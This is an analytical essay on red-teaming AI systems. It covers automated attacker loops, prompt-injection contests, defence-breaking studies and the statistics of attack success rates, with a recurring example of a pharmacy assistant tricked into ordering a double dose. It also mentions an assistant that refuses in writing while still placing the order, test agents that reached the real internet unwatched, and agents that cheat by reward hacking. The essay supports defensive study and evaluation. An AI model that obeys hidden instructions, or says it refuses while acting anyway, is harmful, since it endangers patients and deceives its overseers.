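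The pharmacy can run its double-dose conversations in the same way whenever it changes the assistant or its supplier updates the model. These tests catch the return of a known fault, but they do not replace a new exercise. Ahmad and colleagues caution that findings go out of date as systems change, and old attacks cannot reveal a weakness introduced by a new feature.

### Disclosure

The owner usually decides who learns the results. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it checks their publications for confidential information and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by several organisations. Contract extracts that OpenAI published treat the output of unreleased models as confidential. These terms protect trade secrets, but they also let the company delay or block an embarrassing report.

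Ahmad and colleagues list the spread of little-known jailbreaks as a risk of red teaming. But other companies' products may have the same flaw, and those companies need to know about it. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) favour coordination centres that would send standard reports to everyone affected, and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

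The pharmacy reports the findings to its regulator, the supplier of the model and the maker of the ordering software, because other pharmacies use the same software. It publishes a summary after they have had time to fix the problems. The summary states which version the team attacked, for how long, what it found and what remains unfixed, but leaves out the wording of the attacks.

### The dispute over scope

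Besides objecting to secrecy, Majumdar and colleagues argue, as *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* does, that AI red teams look too narrowly at models and start too late. They want red teams involved in seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, for example, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI. Red teams would also keep attacking the model, using the findings from each kind of work to guide the other.

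The two companies' accounts answer part of this criticism. Microsoft's team attacks complete products and ordinary software, and Majumdar and colleagues cite its paper to support their complaint about narrow testing. Ahmad and colleagues also distinguish models from systems and present external red teaming as one method among several. But neither paper describes a red team that questioned whether the company should build a product, or examined the incentives of the people building it. In OpenAI's procedure, outsiders join after there is a model to test.

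A team running the wider programme would examine everything from the first idea to the deletion of old data. It would be doing most of a company's risk management and might have little time to attack anything. Majumdar and colleagues offer no worked example of an organisation doing all this. They admit that it would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI.

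The double-dose finding gives some support to both sides. A sceptic at the design stage could have asked what would happen if the assistant sent a dose that differed from the prescription. With almost no effort, that question would have exposed the weakness in the ordering software before anyone wrote the code. People in a design meeting would have been much less likely to predict that the assistant would refuse a request in writing while carrying it out. The testers learned that by attacking the finished system and reading its logs.

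## Automated attackers and shared contests, 2023 to 2026

The pharmacy's testers read each reply before deciding what to try next. In automated red teaming, software makes that decision, and usually one AI model writes the attacks on another. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model could write huge numbers of test questions, but their simplest method ignored the target's answers. Most later systems work in a loop, so each failure influences the next attack.

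### How the loop works

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, set out the loop in simple notation. The goal, *q*, might be to make the pharmacy's assistant order a double dose. The attack in round *k* is *xₖ*. Each round has up to four steps:

1. The target responds to the attack and leaves a record, *τₖ* = Exec(*q*, *xₖ*). The record covers its replies, its use of tools and the state of the system afterwards, such as the order log.
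2. A judge compares the record with the goal, *yₖ* = J(*q*, *τₖ*). The result is 1 for a success, which ends the loop, and 0 for a failure.
3. After a failure, a critic explains what went wrong, *cₖ* = C(*τₖ*).
4. An attacker model uses the explanation to write the next attack, *xₖ₊₁* = P(*xₖ*, *cₖ*).

At the pharmacy, the attacker model might begin with a false claim about what a doctor said. If the log still shows the right dose, the critic might report that the assistant checked the prescription after receiving the claim. The attacker model would then try to make the check seem unnecessary. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or after a fixed number of rounds.

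Kang and colleagues tested whether the criticism and the attacks should come from the target's own session, with everything the target had just seen and done, or from a separate one. They used the same underlying model for every role and varied only the session. The targets were agents in simulated workplaces, and the judge inspected the state of the simulation as well as the agents' words. Attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks when both roles had separate sessions, and on 63.2% when the target's own session explained its failures. When that session also had to write the next attack, the success rate fell to 46.2%, partly because the model refused much more often.

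The explanations were less useful when the session left out the model's reasoning, and success rates fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. Customers usually cannot see a commercial model's full reasoning, so this method is more useful to the developer's own red team than to an outside attacker.

Automated attackers differ in how they get from one attack to the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three types. Gradient-based methods use the target's internal numbers to calculate changes to an input, but are still unreliable for text. Reinforcement learning retrains the attacker model on the results of its attacks. Search methods leave the attacker model unchanged. They keep a pool of past attacks, have the model rewrite some of them, and use the attacks' scores to decide which ones to develop further.

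### What people still decide

A program can run the loop all night, try hundreds of variations on one idea and repeat the whole set after every repair. But people still choose the goals. If the only goal the pharmacy sets is to obtain a double dose, the program will not test whether an attacker can find out what medicines the neighbours take.

The wording of the goals also matters. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's 2022 study, and had a model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 resulting versions and refined them with PAIR, an iterative method from 2023. The researchers ran each attack against five target models, making 22,500 attempts in total. Very broad and very precise descriptions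 of a harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Including examples raised the success rate, while defining the harm lowered it.

The pharmacy's definitions may be worth keeping even if fewer attacks succeed, because a success rate does not measure whether the attacks concerned the harms that the owner cares about. The experiment shows that two teams could use the same software on the same model and report different rates because they phrased the task differently. Feffer and colleagues reasonably conclude that anyone who publishes automated results should publish the instructions too.

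People also set the judge's standard, and an attacker model may satisfy it without achieving the real aim. Nasr and colleagues once scored an attacker model on how likely it made a target to produce a chosen phrase. The attacker model learned to repeat the phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This raised its score but revealed almost nothing about the defence under test. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

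The number of successful attacks, even genuine ones, can overstate how much they help in defending a model. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden ran two automated tools against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that were new to both. The most successful of these hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller collection in 11.

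The test had only forty tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups. They say this happens because a tool that finds a working trick keeps using it. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters. The 2022 red model that kept asking about being invisible had the same problem. The researchers built a replacement that sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacker model an extra reward for using a new technique.

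### People and programs compared

The largest comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Its tasks are puzzles, such as getting a model to reveal a secret in its instructions. Users can type attacks into a chat window or write a program that sends them. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attacks that 1,674 people made on 30 of these tasks between February 2024 and March 2025.

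People who automated at least part of a task solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. The success rate was 76.9% with full automation and 63.1% with a mix of automated and manual work. Automation was rare, appearing in only 347 of roughly 6,600 pairings of a user with a task, based on an average of about four tasks attempted per user.

Automation helped most with tasks that called for systematic exploration. In one task, a chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table, and a program that kept varying its requests got the secret on its 614th attempt. People sometimes did better when a task needed a fresh idea. One user obtained a secret in 12 messages by disguising the request as a guessing game. On the site's most popular task, 33% of people working by hand succeeded, compared with 27% of the few who automated.

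Successful manual attacks were also quicker, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues elsewhere put the difference at 5.2 times, which does not match these medians. They also point out that people don't write programs for puzzles they can solve in two minutes, so automated attempts tend to involve harder tasks.

A more serious objection is that much of the difference in success rates may come from persistence, which is easier for programs than for people. The researchers had to infer which sessions were automated, and they started by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who tried three times and left would therefore usually count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472 attacks and manual ones only eight. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of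 working, eight attempts would give about an 8% chance of at least one success, and 472 would give about a 99% chance. Persistence is still useful to a red team, but the higher success rate does not mean that the programs had better ideas.

Nasr and colleagues compared people and programs while testing defences. They chose 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose methods that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted theirs, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Their search attack, which had up to 800 attempts at each task, gave these results against defences for agents:

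| Type of defence | How it works | Tasks on which the search attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted material | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | The model practises resisting recorded or generated attacks | 96% |
| Filters | A separate model screens what the agent reads | Over 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
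| Comparison of two runs | The system repeats the task without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

The results depended heavily on the underlying model. With no added defence, the search attack succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Marking the trusted text reduced these rates to 47% and 99%. The table therefore shows that the original tests were too easy, but also that a defence can still help, depending on the model.

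To test human attackers, the researchers held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. They also paid $200 for the shortest working attack on each challenge, to encourage people to keep looking for new ones. In 29 scenarios, people and the search attack faced the same combination of model and defence. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them.

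This compares up to several hundred people per scenario with a single run of the search attack, which would probably have done better with several fresh starts. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the attack.

The two studies are fairly consistent, although they seem to disagree about whether people or programs are better. In both, automation did better than most individuals. People ran the automated attacks on Crucible, using programs they had written or adapted and often combining them with manual work. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that very skilled people, and large groups with varied ideas, could still find attacks that a program working alone would miss. A red team that can afford both should have people look for new kinds of attack and use programs to explore each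 one thoroughly.

These comparisons date from 2025, and attacker models have changed since. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* introduced a model trained specifically to attack other models through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing. OpenAI said existing red-teaming methods could not keep pace with its models. Such an attacker might well beat the 2025 search program. But the targets have also become harder to break, so we can't tell from the older figures how it would compare with the best human attackers now.

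### A contest against AI agents

Contests draw large, varied groups of people, like those that did so well in Nasr and colleagues' study. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the best-known series of contests, hosted on a website called the Arena. According to Gray Swan, 631 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 25 models in its first contest, in September and October 2024.

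The spring 2025 contest was much larger and targeted agents. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and prizes totaled $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers at Gray Swan and the institute, describes 44 scenarios in which agents had rules to follow and simulated tools to use. In one, a user got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records, which is very close to what the pharmacy fears.

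Between March 8 and April 6, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model produced every type of forbidden behaviour at least once. The researchers reported a higher average success rate, 12.7%, because they counted successes by user session. By that measure, instructions hidden in material that the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, while direct requests worked 5.7% of the time. The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, where hidden instructions worked 36.8% of the time and direct requests 4.2%. An agent that can place orders may therefore be at greater risk from the letters and web pages it reads than from its user's requests.

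The total of 62,000 is a poor measure of how many separate weaknesses people found. Some prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, so participants had a reason to reuse a trick that worked, as the automated tools did. AI judges made the first decisions, and human experts from the British and American government institutes heard appeals. Participants would appeal when an attack was wrongly rejected but had no reason to report one that was wrongly accepted, so the judges' errors may have inflated the total.

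*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Gray Swan's next large contest on prompt injection, which had a stricter test of success. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and an AI judge checked the reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

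The participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that few real attackers would have. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up an attack over a longer exchange. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often such attacks happen.

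### The Arena after its relaunch

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored prizes of $300,000, and that new scenarios would appear each week until November 2. Reflection entered its own model, Beam, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the targets included the software around a model in a real product. The report also calls the contest the largest and most realistic of its kind, but this is not an independent opinion because Reflection helped fund the contest.

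The attacks take place in simulated environments. Gray Swan and outside testers try to break out of each environment before it is used, and the company monitors the agents during the contest. A person must control every agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent faces a ban from this and future contests. These precautions address a failure at the AI Security Institute that summer, when agents reached the real internet while nobody was watching them live.

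Models in the public Arena always have their safeguards in place. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with models that have no safeguards. It vets the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders learn much less about the results of these contests.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that the work has become harder. In the 2024 contest, people could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and some Chinese open models took only minutes. Developers have since made their models much more robust. The targets have also changed from chatbots to agents, and setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. As a result, he said, fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The most successful attacker on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer. Fredrikson still thinks a student with no technical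 background could become competent without years of experience, and the new Arena includes beginners' challenges and training certificates.

Fredrikson has an interest in this account because his company sells testing to the developers whose safeguards he praises, and its network of testers is worth more if good testers are scarce. The Arena's numbers do not show whether he is right. Almost 2,000 people entered the agent contest in spring 2025 and only 464 entered the later prompt injection contest, but the later one was shorter and offered $40,000 in prizes instead of $171,800.

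### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft chose to pay for expertise in advance instead of offering prizes. Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance on July 27 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He argued that many serious failures involve a specialist subject, a language or a region that no single company's team knows well. In OpenAI's earlier testing of GPT-4, for example, only a tester who wrote in Farsi noticed that the model made up more in that language.

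Through the alliance, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents for research on AI safety and security. It attached no conditions because it did not want to steer the research towards its own products. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists who can join its red team's exercises when their expertise is needed.

The gifts seem to be small. The University of Washington received $25,000 for Emily Tseng's research group (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000. That amount can help a group already studying the subject, but $25,000 would not pay a researcher's salary for long. The network of specialists may matter more to Microsoft's testing than the money.

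### How these arrangements compare with the 2020 proposal

The 2020 report proposed a community of red-teaming professionals from different organisations who would share costs and findings. The newer arrangements serve some of the same purposes.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community proposed in 2020 | Professionals from several organisations | Members, jointly | Members, with advice for other developers |
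| Public Arena contests | Anyone who enters | Mainly AI developers, with government support in 2025 | Developers see attacks on their own models, and the public sees overall results |
| Private Arena contests | Vetted participants | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer, since participants sign non-disclosure agreements |
| Microsoft's university gifts | 18 research groups | Microsoft | Researchers work independently of Microsoft |
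| Microsoft's specialist network | Experts in particular subjects, languages or regions | Not specified | Not specified |

The Arena comes closest to the proposal's main aim of having somebody learn which attacks work on many companies' systems. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Some worked across several developers' models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own model and on openly available ones, and gave the British and American institutes everything. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the American centre helped plan the analysis and will use the data to improve its own security tests.

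This resembles the independent third party that Avin and colleagues suggested in 2021 to protect companies' secrets. But Gray Swan earns money from the developers it tests, a conflict of interest that the 2020 report raised as a concern about auditors. The government institutes do not depend on developers for income, and because they hold the full data, they could notice if a published summary made a sponsor look better than it should.

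The Arena has done less for small developers. The 2020 report hoped they would get a red team they could not afford alone, but large companies have paid for most of the prizes and received the attacks on their own models. Everyone else can use the free testing software that Dziemian and colleagues released, along with 95 attacks that worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones. That makes the attacks safer to publish but less useful to a company that wants to test a strong product.

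Gray Swan's Arena costs little per conversation because most people who enter win little or nothing. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company has paid out more than $1 million since 2024 for 8.5 million conversations, or roughly 12 cents each. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 cost about $1.50 per attack. By June 2025, Gray Swan had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among the participants (Gray Swan, 2025). The 2020 report seems to have had shared, salaried expertise in mind, and a profession in which beginners work for the chance of a prize is still some way from that.

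The report's warning about uniform methods also applies here, because developers who rely on one company's contests all depend on the scenarios and judges it chooses. Gray Swan reduces this risk by writing new scenarios for each contest and letting thousands of people invent their own attacks. Microsoft's gifts to 18 groups may help more in the long run, because groups that choose their own questions are less likely to miss the same problems.

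None of these arrangements requires a developer to tell the public what it did with the attacks it received. A pharmacy choosing a model for its assistant can find out how often contestants' attacks succeeded against each model, but not whether the developer has since fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploited.

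## What a red-team result can and cannot show

A pharmacy that looks up attack success rates before choosing a model can easily misread them, partly because many of these rates describe a single attempt, and attackers can try again.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, regardless of how the other attempts turn out. Then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 10% of attempts work, an attacker who makes ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The double-dose attack on the pharmacy's assistant worked in 6 of 20 attempts, so a patient who tried it five times would have had about an 83% chance of getting the extra tablets.

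A similar calculation applies when every attempt fails. After 300 independent failures, *p* may still be above zero, but the red team can calculate how large it could be before 300 straight failures became very unlikely. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 1%. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound, and for any large number of failures *n* it is close to 3/*n*. But if *p* were 1%, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so the team has not ruled out that the next attacker who tries 300 times will succeed.

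After the pharmacy's engineers repaired the ordering software, the team repeated the original attack only 20 times, and it failed every time. Those 20 failures give an upper bound of about 14% on its success rate, which would be alarming if there were no other evidence. The engineers can be more confident because they know why the attack now fails. The software rejects any dose that differs from the prescription.

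### Attackers who adapt, and goals of unequal difficulty

Both calculations assume that *p* stays the same, but it changes when attackers learn from their failures. A person who has read 299 refusals may write a much better 300th attack. NIST has argued that security evaluations must keep adapting because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. The error can be large. Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to break defences whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Testing more fixed attacks would only have lowered the designers' upper bound on *p* and made them more confident in a wrong estimate.

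The calculations also go wrong when some goals are much easier to achieve than others. Suppose attacks on each of two models succeed 10% of the time on average. Against the first model, every goal has a 10% chance per attempt, so an attacker who tries each goal ten times will achieve about 65% of them. Against the second, attacks always succeed on one goal in ten and never on the rest, so the same attacker will achieve only 10%. Real models fall in between. If attempts are independent, putting an average rate into the formula overstates how many goals an attacker who keeps trying will achieve.

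*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In this model, the share of goals the attacker has still not achieved after *N* attempts at each shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ. When many goals are nearly impossible, α is small and extra attempts help the attacker less.

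For example, suppose an attacker has failed to achieve 60% of its goals after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts at each, the unachieved share would be 0.6 × 0.1⁰·⁴, or about 24%, so the attacker would have achieved about 76% of the goals. An evaluator who assumed that all the goals were equally hard would have predicted 99%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict success rates after 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of two attacks can depend on how many attempts the testers make. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the characters in a prompt worked less often than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but had achieved more goals by the 15th.

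*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the fixed exponent. In experiments on small open models, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli assumed a different distribution of difficulty, with fewer nearly impossible goals, and used it to predict the results of 10,000 attempts from the results of 100 or fewer. If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will understate how often a very persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Most of these experiments added noise to the target's internal numbers, which customers of a commercial model cannot do. Both forecasting methods treat attempts as independent, so neither can predict the success of an attacker who learns from earlier attempts.

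Unequal difficulty weakens the upper bound too. If the 300 failures were 30 attempts at each of 10 goals, and the result depended only on the goal, the team would have made only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would be 26%. Even a true rate of 1% may mean that one attack in a hundred works every time, so anyone who learns of that attack will always succeed with it.

### When two success rates are comparable

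Developers often cite success rates to show that a model is safer than its predecessor or a rival. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (January 2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft argued that such comparisons often lack support. They began with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. Those figures describe only the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, doctors have to infer something about other patients, and survival has to be a good measure of "better". The conclusion would not follow if the trial had measured survival over two years for one treatment and three years for the other.

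Testers cannot directly observe the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, so they estimate it with a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues want the threat model to specify what counts as success, which goals attackers might have and how likely each is, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources.

They give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each success rate accurately measures its own probability. Confidence intervals cannot establish either condition, because they account for chance variation but not for systematic error.

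#### How attempts are counted

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for its own attack against Meta's Llama 2 and 31% for a rival attack. Its researchers generated one reply per goal with the rival attack but 392 with their own, eight under each of 49 settings, and submitted the most promising one for judgment. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success about 98% of the time. The two success rates are therefore weak evidence of which attack is better.

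Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. The success rate for single replies stayed around 20% under nearly all settings. When they counted a prompt as a success if any of its 49 replies was harmful, the rate rose with temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. Higher temperatures made a harmful reply less likely for many prompts but raised the chance slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance per reply can make at least one harmful reply likely in 49 tries.

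They also sent Llama 2 each of 160 plain requests 50 times, without any jailbreak, and got at least one reply judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries each against the same model. It reported a success rate of 88% for the best method and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the same counting problem can arise with any model. Anyone who claims that a complicated jailbreak works should show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

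Researchers also use the term "attack success rate" for other quantities. They differ in whether they test an attack on the goals they used to develop it or on new ones, and in whether they look for one attack that works on every goal or write a separate attack for each.

#### Which goals are chosen

The earlier study's 160 requests were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of them succeeded without a jailbreak, and the rate exceeded 80% in some categories. Some of these successes may not have been safety failures, because not every request violated the policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.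 Yet the earlier study had presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure to enforce the policy.

Comparisons between topics have a similar problem. If a model complies with 30% of requests about crime and 10% of requests for hate speech, the crime requests may have been harder to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginners' test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The two rates would be comparable if both sets of requests were drawn from real users' requests, because they would then show which failure was more common in practice.

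#### How the judge errs

A judge can make two equally safe systems look different, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks on each system really succeed, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. These figures are consistent with the following counts for 100 attacks on each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
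| Harmful replies the judge recognises | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless replies it wrongly counts as harmful | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

In general, suppose *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of harmful replies that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as harmful. The measured rate is on average *m* = *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), so *a* = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), which is 50% for both systems. A red team can therefore correct its results by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each target to estimate *t* and *f*. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely report judges' errors separately for each target.

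In one study, two judges ranked the same two models in opposite orders. A judge that followed fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Few published comparisons would fully meet both of the paper's conditions, but some are still informative. Judge errors like those in the table can explain a gap of 14 percentage points, but they can hardly explain a gap of 70 if both systems faced the same goals and the same number of attempts. The argument applies most strongly to rankings in which neighbouring models differ by a few points.

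### How much the instructions matter

Two exercises may also differ in what the organisers told the attackers to do. For their 2026 study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. They identified thirteen ways in which instructions varied. Four concern the text: how narrowly it names the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. Three concern the attackers' expertise, roles and incentives. The other six are the target and how attackers reach it, the rules of conduct, the method of evaluation, the format for reporting, the limits on time or queries, and whether everyone works at the same time.

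Instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and exercises lasted from half an hour to two weeks. Instructions for people frequently listed things they must not do, while AI agents were often told that no ethical constraints applied. Giving agents that instruction looks unwise after AISI's agents attacked real systems in July 2026.

The experiment used 45 versions of the instructions, which came from five real texts and varied in the kind of harm and the level of detail. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each reply out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

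| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded | Assigned or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | 12.5–14.6% for physical harm, 15.3–19.2% for harm to autonomy, 16.0–22.7% for psychological harm | Assigned |
| Level of detail | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% precise | Assigned |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long | Observed |
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without | Observed |
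| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without | Observed |

Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail and kept the attacker, its method and the judge fixed, so the experiment gives good evidence that these two features changed the results. They recorded the other three features only after producing the 45 versions. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended entirely on which of the five original texts it came from, and those texts differed in many other ways. Those other differences may explain why the success rate was higher with examples and lower with definitions. Running thousands of attacks does not solve this problem, because there were only five original texts.

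The averages for level of detail also hide differences between harms. More detail steadily reduced the success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy, and the recovery in the average success rate at the most precise level came entirely from psychological harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and precise ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals.

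Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much each choice affected the odds of success, which are the successes divided by the failures. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21% respectively. They conclude that an exercise's focus matters nearly as much as its target. This may not hold more widely, because they used only three kinds of harm and five open models, three of them made by Mistral. A more varied set of targets would probably have made the choice of model matter more. But the patterns recurred when they used an unnamed frontier model as the attacker and then as a target.

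When a red team finds few problems of some kind, its instructions may be part of the reason. The team's results can't show whether a particular harm exists if nobody told the team to look for it.

### Reading a public score

Gray Swan publishes its benchmark and Arena results on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which had 78 model reports at the start of December 2026. Its newest contest, Hazard Hunt November '26, ran from November 16 to 27. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker ranks 24 models but gives the number tested as 26.

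Each message from a user counts as one attempt here, so someone who succeeds only on the last message of a ten-message conversation has one success in ten attempts. Another contest might count the whole conversation as one successful attack. The 2.8% therefore cannot be compared with the 12.7% that researchers reported for the spring 2025 contest, which they counted by user session.

The average success rate of 2.8% per message also describes neither the typical participant nor the experts, because the messages did not have equal and independent chances of success. If they had, a participant who sent 100 messages would have had about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average, yet only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, but those who succeeded did so an average of 133 times each, which suggests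 that skill was uneven and that some people reused attacks that worked.

Comparing models is more useful. If each message had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 25 messages to have a 95% chance of succeeding against the weakest model and about 1,000 against the strongest. These estimates are rough, but a 38-fold difference within one contest is unlikely to come from the judge alone. Differences among the strongest models are much less certain. If a judge wrongly accepted one in 500 failed attempts, those errors would account for about two-thirds of a 0.3% success rate.

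The tracker's model reports also list different kinds of percentage side by side. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Gray Swan gives 1.4% for chemical misuse, 2.9% for biological misuse and 0.8% for reward hacking. The misuse figures are the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. The reward-hacking figure is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. The biological figure may be higher than the chemical one because the biological attacks were better, so the two figures don't show that the model's biological safeguards are half as good as its chemical ones.

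Gray Swan has a commercial interest in how people regard these scores. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a model at release. The company lets anyone reuse the data behind its charts, so outsiders can check some of its comparisons. It keeps the benchmark questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes the choice of goals harder to examine.

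### Discovery or measurement

Given these difficulties, one view is that red teams should look for unknown faults and leave scoring to other tests. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism, because an exercise meant only to prove that a fault exists does not need a success rate. They also note that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative method that can come before automated, quantitative tests. The pharmacy's engineers did not need to know whether the double-dose attack worked 20% or 40% of the time before deciding to fix the ordering software.

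Scoring can also make red teams worse at finding new weaknesses, because a team that wants a high success rate has a reason to pick easy goals and repeat whatever works, as automated attackers and contestants have done. People tend to read too much into scores, too. CSET (2025) warned that they often treat a red-team result as a guarantee, when it is a snapshot taken under specific conditions, and it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none.

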